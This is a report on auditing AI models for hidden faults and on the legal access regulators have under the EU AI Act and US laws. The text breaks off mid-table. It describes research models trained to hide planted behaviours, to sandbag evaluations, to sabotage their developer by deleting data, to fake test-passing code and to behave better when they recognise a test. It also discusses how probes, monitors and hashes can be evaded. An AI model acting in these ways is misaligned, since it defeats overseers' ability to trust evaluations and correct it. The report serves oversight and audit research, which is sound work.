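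The agent could chat with the model from the Marks game, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the tools led it to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and it confirmed this by questioning the model. It found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. Its most common failing was fixating on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They report that interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were both key to winning.

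The 42% is probably a little high, because Anthropic developed the agent on the same game it used for the test. The agents also lost track of long investigations, which people usually don't do, so a tool that helps an agent might not help a human auditor as much.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Testing one model with one hidden objective cannot show which methods work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost every answer, while others, such as a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain situations. Most of the team worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

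The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, by training models on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained each model not to admit its behaviour, using one of two methods, which produced 56 models in total. In an earlier account of the project, Sheshadri and colleagues report that before that training, models trained on documents admitted their behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations to about 9%. After the tougher of the two methods, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

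An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then audited every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and most sets added one tool. At the end of each run, the agent listed up to ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if a separate AI model judged any of them correct.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Needs internal access? | Success rate |
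|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion with many generated inputs | No | 58.0% |
| Sampling of user messages with many generated inputs | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with many generated inputs | No | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated inputs | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools work because a language model continues whatever text it receives. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer and the model finishes it. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message, and in text completion it continues plain text outside any conversation. These methods can bring out things the model has learned not to reveal in its normal role as an assistant. They worked well only when another AI model produced a wide range of inputs for them. In two-thirds of the runs, an agent left to use text completion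 by itself never tried it.

The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that learned from documents and had the milder training against admissions, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the tougher training. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, an older method related to the Jacobian lens, helped little on any type of model.

A sparse autoencoder, an internal tool, helped an agent find a fault that ordinary chat usually missed, but other methods found it more often. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. On one of these models, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 with the autoencoder, because features about AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. Prefilling and text completion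 with generated inputs each succeeded in 15 runs. An activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, succeeded in 14.

In another case the internal tools did not help. A model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. An agent investigating the model found this in 14 or 15 runs out of 16, depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, by having the model write user messages. The model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea of comparing how it treats people from different companies.

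Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an agent can fail to use the right evidence even when a tool produces it. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test results. The autoencoder listed a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was close to the answer, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the fault. Steering towards honesty did harm, because the steered models often admitted to misconduct they had not committed, and the agents pursued these false leads.

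All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the scoring rule does not penalise the agent for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. The figures therefore measure how often the agent finds a fault that is there, but not how often it would report a fault in a sound model, which also matters to a regulator.

### A British game with innocent models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own auditing game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The game tested whether auditors can detect a model that sandbags, meaning it performs below its true ability in a test, and it included models that did not sandbag. If a developer chooses safeguards by testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, a sandbagging model could be released to the public with too few safeguards.

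A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged and three of which did not. It also gave some of them harmless odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to examine the models and could access their weights but not train them. In a second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train them. To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each of the other three, and support its claims of sandbagging with evidence the referee could follow.

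| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

In phase one, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three innocent models. It concluded that Cedar, the sandbagger it missed, was the only model fit for release. In phase two, it again caught one of two sandbaggers and accused two of the three innocent models. The team was partly lucky to be right about Oak in phase one, because it most strongly suspected Oak of sandbagging on a reasoning test where Oak was not doing so. The team may also have exaggerated its probabilities, since the rules rewarded confidence.

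The blue team had trained probes to distinguish honest from deceptive statements in each model's activations. The probes gave clearly raised scores for Cedar across many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. Reading Cedar's answers and trying different prompts had revealed nothing suspicious. So an internal method had picked up a fault that the outside tests missed, but the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them.

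The blue team had good reasons to doubt the probe results. The probes also responded to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak, and the team had no clean way to subtract this effect. Maple's scores looked high only because the team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the difference disappeared with a larger set. The probes did not work on Oak, but the team noticed this in its own checks and ignored the probes there. A supervisor given the same results would have needed error rates from models with a known answer, and the blue team had very few such models.

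Training was the most effective method. The blue team trained the model on one correct solution to a test question and repeated the test. Cedar's results jumped, so the team reversed its verdict. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak, but the researchers found after the game that it would have raised Oak's result by about 35 percentage points on the one test where it sandbagged. Innocent models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a science test, and the team continued to suspect it.

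Taylor and colleagues conclude from this that it may be easier to bring out a model's true ability than to prove that it was sandbagging. An agency that wants to know how dangerous a model is can train away any underperformance and measure the result, without first deciding whether the model was sandbagging. The agency would have to decide that before accusing a developer of submitting a rigged model, and the method raises too many false alarms to support such an accusation.

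The researchers tried sparse autoencoders only after they knew which models were sandbagging. Some features active in the two sandbaggers had suggestive labels, such as one about acknowledging that information may be incorrect. But in the untouched Llama model, the most active feature during the same tests concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model had not refused anything. An auditor could easily have read that as a sign of sandbagging too. The researchers still disagree about whether autoencoders would have helped.

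Three innocent models are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Even a method that flags only 37% of innocent models would flag three in a row about one time in twenty. The red team also wasn't allowed to train its models to defeat internal detectors. A dishonest developer could do this, so probes could do worse on its models.

### Catching an open saboteur from outside

Auditors can find some faults without internal access. Anthropic uses its own models to write research code and monitor other AI systems, so a model that sabotaged this work could make the next generation less safe. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a shortened version of the company's pre-release audit would expose such a model.

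Researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and added two innocent versions. An automated program, Petri, produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. Sam Bowman, a co-author who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge all five models from the results. He classified all five correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to harm the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each innocent model. Of the saboteurs, he wrote that he "would try hard to block broad deployment".

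Petri's summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The transcripts contained evidence against the other two, including written statements that the model intended to cause damage, but Petri lost that evidence when it averaged thousands of conversations. Bowman found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Internal access would not have fixed this weakness, because the evidence was already in the transcripts and someone needed to read them.

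The saboteurs did not try to hide, and Treutlein and colleagues describe their result as a test of basic cases only. They suggest next testing models that conceal their aims or recognise when they are being audited.

### Evaluation awareness inside released models

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better because of it, a fault that can arise without anyone planting it. The model may not write down that it has recognised a test, so Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also describes a search of the model's activations. The researchers looked for features that became stronger on test scenarios during training, and several of these responded to fake or suspicious content.

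The researchers then suppressed features linked to recognising a test and repeated some of the tests. In several cases the model misbehaved more often than before, and more often than when they suppressed random features. Part of its good behaviour in those tests therefore seems to have depended on these features. With outside tests alone, researchers can compare transcripts where the model writes that it is being tested with those where it doesn't, as Apollo and OpenAI did, but they cannot switch the recognition off.

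A feature that responds to suspicious content may also help a model notice real fraud, so suppressing it might make the model less wary in general. Some of the extra misbehaviour would then have nothing to do with tests. The random controls do not rule this out, because a random feature is unlikely to affect wariness.

The finding made Anthropic more cautious about its test results, but it did not stop the release. The company judged that Sonnet 4.5 compared well with its earlier models even with the features suppressed, and published the system card the day it released the model. Anthropic therefore based its decision on a comparison of behaviour, and used internal evidence to check how far to trust that comparison.

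An experiment with a deliberately planted behaviour supports the general approach. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda (2025) trained a model to add certain labels to its computer code only when it recognised a test. When they steered its activations away from the idea of being tested, it wrote code as it would in normal use, even if the prompt contained a cue it had learned to associate with tests. They calculated the steering direction from the model before this training, so the method did not depend on knowing what the planted behaviour was. It is still uncertain whether this works for a habit that a model picks up by itself.

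The Transformer Circuits Thread also presents audit findings as case studies for its method of translating activations into sentences, and checks the findings with independent methods. These checks matter because the program that writes the sentences can produce fluent, believable descriptions of what a model represents that are wrong.

Auditors can also address this problem from outside the model by making tests harder to recognise. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor the instructions, tool descriptions and code that real deployments use. The average score on their measure of how well audit transcripts pass for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. This could mean that recognising the test had little influence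 on cheating, or that the improved tests were still too easy to recognise.

### What other laboratories have found

The nearest equivalent from another company is *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025), which studied a fault that the researchers had not trained in directly. Models trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

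The OpenAI team compared activations before and after the training and found a feature it called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in a normal model produced harmful answers, and suppressing it in a misaligned model reduced them. The team also trained models on different mixes of good and bad examples. In some of these models, the feature was already more active while the behavioural test still found no misalignment. This is some of the best evidence that an internal measurement can give an earlier warning than an outside test. However, the behavioural test used a limited set of questions, and a broader one might have caught the problem just as early.

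Outside evaluators have done much less of this work. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran behavioural alignment tests on each other's leading public models, mainly to find out what harmful actions the models might take. Apollo's work on Claude Opus 4.6 and METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack also relied on what models did and wrote. AISI's game shows that a public body has people who can use probes and autoencoders, but the game used models with public weights that AISI's own staff and partners had altered.

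### How far does the record carry over?

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. When developers train a model on a narrow set of examples, the training changes a small and readable part of its activations. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and co-authors (2025), who had an AI agent compare activations before and after such training. It inferred the subject of the training data much more accurately than an agent that could only prompt the model. A fault that develops gradually from billions of varied examples might leave no such trace. The success rates of internal tools in these games could therefore be higher than they would be for natural faults.

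In other ways, a planted fault can be harder to find. The red team in AISI's game trained sandbagging directly into its models, so the models didn't need to reason in writing about when to underperform. A model that developed the strategy without such training might have to reason about it in its chain of thought, where an auditor could read it. Nobody knows which effect is larger. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest, which shows how much the type of training matters. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points. A supervisor who receives a detection rate should ask what kind of model it came from and whether the result held for other kinds.

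The developers also choose which results to publish. Lan and colleagues list cherry-picking among the common faults of research on model internals, and recommend testing methods on random or complete sets of cases and reporting the failures. System cards do not meet this standard, since a company can describe a few features that had a clear interpretation and leave out hundreds that did not. Several of the least flattering results come from the laboratories themselves, which is some reassurance. Google DeepMind published its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders, and researchers at Anthropic helped to show that prompting beat the company's favoured internal tools. The *AuditBench* and AISI models are public, so others can repeat those tests, but nobody outside Anthropic can do the same for the features in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

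The good results of simple methods are harder to explain away. *AuditBench* is the main example. Another is *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf and colleagues, 2026), whose title states its finding. Model diffing means finding the differences between two versions of a model. Defenders of internal methods can plausibly reply that the tools are still immature. The raw output of an autoencoder is long and noisy, and Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter it in several stages before their agent could use it. A more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might have recognised the clue about competitive programming, but it would also ask better questions when prompting.

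Orgad and colleagues doubt that black-box tests alone can ever rule out a hidden trigger, and they conclude that nobody can fully establish a model's goals without interpretability. They are right about the limit of outside tests, but searching a model's activations and finding nothing does not rule out a fault either.

Cedar is the better argument for keeping internal methods in an audit. The blue team could find nothing suspicious in its answers, and the probes provided the only evidence against it until the team was allowed to train it. An auditor could have used the raised probe scores to decide which model to train first. The agents in *AuditBench* used their tools in much the same way. The autoencoder suggested that a model had unusual views on AI regulation, and the agent then confirmed this by asking the model.

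## What can overseers see of a frontier model, and what access do they need?

The blue team could run probes on Cedar because the game's organisers had given the team the model's weights. An overseer who suspects a problem with a commercial model has only the documents the law requires the developer to write, whatever the law lets her examine, and anything else the developer agrees to show her.

A duty to disclose requires the developer to write a document, while a power to examine lets someone else experiment on the model. The difference is especially important for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, because probing and patching are experiments. A developer can report the results, but nobody outside the company can repeat the experiments without access to the model's internals.

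### What developers have to write down

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to prepare technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Arab48's news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Providers of these models must test them (including with deliberate attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattack. These duties began on 2 August 2025, with a transitional period for older models.

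None of this gives an overseer the model itself. Authorities receive the technical documentation on request, but it describes the model much as a manual describes a machine.

Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. Its chapter on severe risks, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, commits signatories to sending a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The report is due by the time the model is released, though the office can allow a short delay. It must justify the company's view that the remaining risks are acceptable and include all relevant test results. For each relevant test, the company must also attach at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's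 inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks. Five samples are unlikely to reveal a rare fault, but requiring random selection prevents companies from simply picking the most flattering ones.

The code's examples of changes to report also include a chain of thought becoming less readable, if this affects how well a safeguard works. A supervisor who relies on the model's written reasoning would want to know about such a change before release.

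### What the Commission can demand to see

The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets it request a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance, which could plausibly include the results of probes the provider has already run. The Commission still relies on the provider's own account, although the provider risks a fine if that account is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

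*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting the board of member-state representatives. The Office can do this if the information gathered under Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The article mentions access through APIs (interfaces through which programs exchange requests), other technical means and source code, but does not mention weights.

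The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) fills that gap. Under the regulation, access may include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model", and it can extend to everything the company's own employees can access. The company must not impose technical limits that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

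Inspecting and modifying a model's state while it runs fairly describes probing and steering, although the regulation never uses the word "activations". Regardless of the wording, anyone who can run the model from its weights can record its activations. On paper, the Commission can therefore obtain all the access that mechanistic interpretability requires.

The access the Commission demands must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so a company could object if asked for a model's weights to check a copyright policy. Article 92 also covers only general-purpose models. The network that refused the loan applicant only scores credit, so the Commission could not use Article 92 to look for the postcode pattern.

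The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months, but such a contract does not automatically disqualify them. The rule could still affect many of the best candidates, because the field is small and evaluators such as METR and Apollo gained much of their experience by working with developers.

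### The first requests for information

A few months earlier, the Commission had to rely on companies to offer access. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had volunteered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Commission had also met Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview, but they had not yet discussed access. The UK AI Security Institute had already tested that model.

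The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August, after the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure of similar intrusions. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a legal bulletin, describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. News reports often merge the two, which makes the safety inquiry look broader than it may be. For example, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives a single total of more than thirty companies for both subjects.

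Reports also differ on who received the safety questions. The cash.ch headline *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic, while Arab48 reported on 11 October that the Commission had not identified any recipient and was still reviewing the replies. A request does not mean the Commission has found a breach of the law. If it does find one, it can fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

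The Commission does not appear to have used Article 92 yet. It is building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the technology site Heise. Until these are ready, the Commission may have no suitable place to hold a model's weights, even if it has the right to examine them.

### What the code promises to outside evaluators

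The code's examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, attempts to break the model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous, but not interpretability. The code comes closest to requiring interpretability in a clause on resources, which promises evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", "model activations, gradients, logits" and other raw outputs. A gradient measures how much an output would change if each input or weight changed slightly. The code also lists "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" among the possible sources of systemic risk.

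Under the code, this clause covers independent outside evaluators as well as the company's own staff. A company must use such evaluators before release unless the new model is about as safe as an earlier one that has already gone through the process, or the company searches early and finds nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

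Much depends on the word "appropriate", which the code defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative approach. A company could argue that black-box tests are best practice and enough for its model. An evaluator who wants to run probes could reply that the code also requires state-of-the-art methods to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers, and that probes are among the few available. The code does not settle this dispute, which I expect to be common.

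After release, outside evaluators get narrower access. Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any chains of thought. The code does not mention activations here. A company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules, and it normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

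### American laws and voluntary pledges

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and outside evaluators' role in it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The law sets up no system for state officials to inspect weights or activations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports, which a developer can provide without giving anyone access to its model.

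Two other Californian proposals, both from 2025, cover auditors and certifiers. AB 1405, as introduced, would have AI auditors enrol with the state. This would make them easier to hold to account but would not entitle them to see a model's internals. SB 813 would let state-approved private bodies certify models. Such a body could require access to a model's internals before certifying it, provided developers wanted the certificate enough to agree.

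Illinois SB 315 provides for audits as well as disclosure. How much an audit adds depends on what the auditor checks. An auditor can use records and interviews to check whether a company followed its own safety framework, and may never need to run the model. To check whether the company's claims about the model are true, however, she needs to test the model.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match that commitment, the news agency ANI reported. An embedded evaluator could see a model during development, when the company can still change it easily, but may have far fewer permissions than employees. The Commission's regulation offers a useful standard for these pledges, because it allows access up to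 the level that employees have.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. An external auditor could examine a company's controls without inspecting its models, so the accord offers little support to anyone who needs internal access.

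### Three levels of access and the methods they allow

Charnock and colleagues tried to give "appropriate" a more definite meaning. They propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and match them to the code's best practice, state of the art and more innovative methods. The match is their own reading of the code, based on what companies have made public. Each level includes everything in the level above it in this table:

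| Level | What the evaluator can use | Methods this allows |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | The unreleased model, earlier versions from training, a version without safety training, the raw chain of thought, and a switch for the safety filters | Matched pairs, hint experiments, automated prompting, reading the model's reasoning |
| AL2, grey-box | Training on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks words, the probability of each output token, and the safety filters' responses | Training away deliberate underperformance, measuring rare answers precisely |
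| AL3, white-box | Activations, gradients and logits, training with the evaluator's own objective, and the safety filters themselves | Probes, sparse autoencoders, patching, steering, attribution graphs, the Jacobian lens |

The probabilities at AL2 save a great deal of work. Suppose an auditor repeats the hiring test on a model that answers "yes" to one application with a probability of 62%. If she sees only the answers, she has to estimate this figure from n repeated runs, with a standard error of

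√(0.62 × 0.38 / n)

To bring the error down to one percentage point, she needs about 2,400 runs for that one application. If the company lets her see the token probabilities, she can read the figure from a single run.

AL2 would also have allowed the training that exposed Cedar, but not the probes. Charnock and colleagues count some activations as grey-box access but include them only at AL3. If an evaluator plans to use probes, a contract for "AL2" or "grey-box access" should therefore specify which layers' activations she will receive.

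*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) draws finer distinctions between levels of access that fall between black-box and full white-box. An evaluator with data from single layers can use sparse autoencoders and steering, but tracing a circuit takes more comprehensive access because the evaluator has to follow the computation across layers. A developer that refuses full white-box access could still offer data from one or two layers, which might be enough for a probe.

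Evaluators also need information and time. AL3 comes with a detailed breakdown of the training data and the company's full internal test reports. All three levels allow at least 20 business days, which the code considers appropriate for most risks and methods, but Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. An evaluator with full white-box access for a week might achieve less than one with AL2 access for a month, because she would spend much of the week getting her tools to work on an unfamiliar model.

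Charnock and colleagues think today's companies could clearly provide AL2. As of January 2026, they had found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model, so AL3 is still largely a proposal.

### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that seeing only a system's inputs and outputs is not enough, at least for a rigorous audit. An auditor with only this access cannot study the parts of the system separately, so she may find a failure without being able to say where it comes from or how to fix it. Her search for failures is also much less efficient.

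A prompt of 100 tokens shows why. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are about 100 × 100,000 = 10 million ways to replace a single one. A black-box auditor looking for a replacement that makes the model produce something dangerous would have to try them one at a time. With gradients, she can estimate the effect of each replacement from one run forwards and one backwards through the network:

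change in L ≈ (e_new − e_old) · ∂L/∂e_old

L measures how strongly the model tends towards the dangerous output, and each e is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. The estimate is rough, so she then tests the few hundred most promising replacements properly. Charnock and colleagues cite later experiments in which attacks on a model's internals exposed harmful behaviour that prompting had not revealed.

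Tlaie and Farrell go further and compare black-box evaluation to asking a machine whether it is safe, which is unfair to the better black-box methods. A matched-pair audit doesn't rely on what the model says about its own safety, and in *AuditBench* well-designed prompting found more planted faults than the internal tools did. Casper and colleagues' position is easier to defend because they claim only that black-box access is insufficient, and an auditor with white-box access can still use every black-box method. The question for a regulator is whether the methods that white-box access adds justify the extra risk and expense.

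### Stolen weights, trade secrets and scarce experts

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, so developers have good reason to refuse to send them to an evaluator, whose security may be much weaker than theirs. The usual solution is what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, in which the weights stay on the developer's servers and the evaluator runs her analysis there, receiving only the results.

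Even results can leak information. A language model computes its logits by multiplying the final list of d activations, h, by a table W with one row for each token:

logits = W·h

The lists of logits a model returns can vary in only d independent directions, where d is the model's width, however many prompts an evaluator sends. An evaluator who collects more than d complete lists can therefore find the width by counting the directions. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Carlini and co-authors (2024) that recovered such details from the probabilities a model returned. The width is a design choice that competitors would like to know, but learning it is very far from stealing the model. A developer can make the width harder to recover by rounding the numbers or limiting the number of queries, though both also make honest measurements less precise.

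On-site work avoids sending data outside the company. Companies in other industries already use supervised reading rooms, escorts and background checks. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". A year later, researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days inside OpenAI, which shows that short visits are possible. They studied transcripts, however, and did not examine the model's internals.

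A developer can also run an evaluator's tests itself while the evaluator watches. This protects the weights well, but it shows the company exactly what the tests are, so it could train its next model to pass them. To prevent this, the code forbids signatories from storing or analysing evaluators' test runs without permission. The Commission can also require a company to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access, where this is necessary to protect the evaluation.

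That creates a problem, because Charnock and colleagues recommend such logs as a defence against theft. If an expert's account were compromised during an evaluation, the breach might go undetected without a log. A third party could keep an encrypted log that neither side opens unless something goes wrong. The regulation does not mention this arrangement, but the Commission could set it as a condition of access.

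Trade secrets are easier to handle than theft because the law already lets a company give confidential material to an authority that must keep it secret, as in the credit-scoring case C-203/22. Experts who work for the Commission have the same duty of secrecy. Confidentiality agreements work less well for general know-how, which evaluators pick up at one developer and take to the next, often without noticing.

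Evaluations also take up engineers' time at the developer and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a dedicated contact person to reduce the burden. A company that spends billions on new models can probably manage the extra work and delay, and smaller firms can get help from the AI Office under the code.

The shortage of experts is the hardest objection to answer. The code suggests that evaluators have a relevant doctorate, a published evaluation method, three years of experience or the equivalent. The Commission can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts, but they have many models and kinds of risk to cover. AISI's blue team had skilled people and access to the weights, and still wrongly identified models as sandbagging. A regulator given full access now might produce more false positives than useful findings, unless it first practised on models with known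 faults.

### Is this the model that people use?

Even a perfect examination applies only to the version the evaluator examined. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change considerably during a 20-day evaluation, so the company may release a different version. A dishonest company could also give the evaluator a copy with problems removed.

An overseer who can reach the weights can use a cryptographic hash, which turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing even one weight produces a different code. She computes the hash of the file she tested, and later does the same for the file on a machine that serves the public. If the codes match, the files are the same. The Commission's regulation covers the infrastructure that hosts a model, so it should allow this check.

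A hash mismatch does not prove fraud, because companies often store weights with fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run. This changes the hash and may slightly change the model's behaviour. The company should register a hash for every version it serves, and the overseer should repeat her most important tests on the versions most people use.

Without access to the servers, she can send the same prompts to the test copy and the public service and compare the answers. If the two models differ on a share d of prompts, the chance that n random prompts show no difference is

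(1 − d)ⁿ

If two models differ on 1% of prompts, a test of 500 prompts would miss the difference less than 1% of the time. If they differ on only one prompt in 100,000, as they might if one had a hidden trigger, the same test would miss it 99.5% of the time. The evaluator also has to switch off randomness and allow for small numerical differences between machines. She should send the prompts from ordinary customer accounts, since a company could recognise an evaluator's account and direct it to a different model.

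Secure hardware offers a stronger check called attestation, in which a processor signs a statement of which program and weights it has loaded. The code already mentions attested hardware as a way to protect weights from theft, and an overseer could use the same signatures to confirm which model is running. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could show that an answer came from a registered set of weights without revealing the weights. Charnock and colleagues expect such tools to need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for very large models.

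Even when the weights match, a model can behave differently with another system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation), another safety filter or new tools. The code requires companies to describe these versions in their reports, and to update them before releasing a deliberate change that undermines their case for the model's safety. An evaluator should record the full configuration with her results so that people can tell later which product the results apply to.

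She also needs the old version to remain available. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR did not have access to the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. The code requires signatories to keep documentation for at least ten years after a model's release, but has no similar rule for the weights.

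## Can an interpretability finding support a regulatory decision?

Suppose a regulator has confirmed that she is testing the network the lender uses, and her team finds that suppressing the postcode direction turns some refusals into acceptances. This finding could easily justify demanding the lender's data, but on its own it would be a poor basis for a fine.

### How much proof each decision needs

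Legal systems usually require more proof when a mistake would do more damage. In most American civil cases, the party making a claim must show that the claim is more likely true than false, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. An authority generally needs only a reason for suspicion to open an inquiry.

The EU AI Act has a similar scale for general-purpose models. Its scientific panel can alert the AI Office when it has "reason to suspect" a concrete risk at Union level. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk if its evaluation of the model raises a "serious and substantiated concern". To impose a fine, it must find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

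| Decision | Proof it needs | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of wrongly not acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | A reason to suspect a fault | Staff time on both sides | Nobody looks at the fault |
| Demand more tests | A specific question that the tests could answer | Weeks of engineers' work | The suspicion remains unresolved |
| Impose conditions | A serious concern with evidence behind it | Customers lose some uses of the model | Harm continues in those uses |
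| Refuse or halt a release | Good evidence of serious harm | Large losses for the developer and its customers | Harm that may be widespread and hard to reverse |
| Fine | Proof of a breach and, in the EU, of intent or negligence | An innocent company pays | Breaking the law remains profitable |
| Prove a fact in a civil court | More likely than not, from evidence the judge admits | The wrong side loses | An injured person gets nothing |

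Few laws put a number on the middle rows, but a simple calculation shows how the costs affect them. Let p be the probability that the model is faulty, W the cost of acting against a sound model, and M the cost of leaving a faulty one alone. Acting is worthwhile if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W, which means

p > W / (W + M)

If a needless inquiry does 1 unit of harm and a missed fault does 30, the threshold for opening an inquiry is a 1/31 probability of a fault, or about 3%. If an undeserved fine does 9 units of harm and a missed one does 1, the threshold for a fine is 90%. The threshold for halting a release could fall anywhere between these. A halt harms the developer far more than an inquiry does, but if the model might help someone attack a power grid, the harm from a missed fault is enormous and a modest probability may be enough. These numbers are invented, and a developer and a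 regulator would disagree about them.

The finding must also inform a decision that people would not otherwise have taken. Orgad and colleagues count an interpretability result as actionable only if it does. If the overseer was already going to open an inquiry because of acceptance rates, the postcode finding did not support that decision, though it may help her choose which records to demand first.

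### Sixty-eight flagged models

Suppose a supervisor screens 1,000 credit models, of which 20 rely on an inferred postcode. Her probe catches 95% of the faulty models and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
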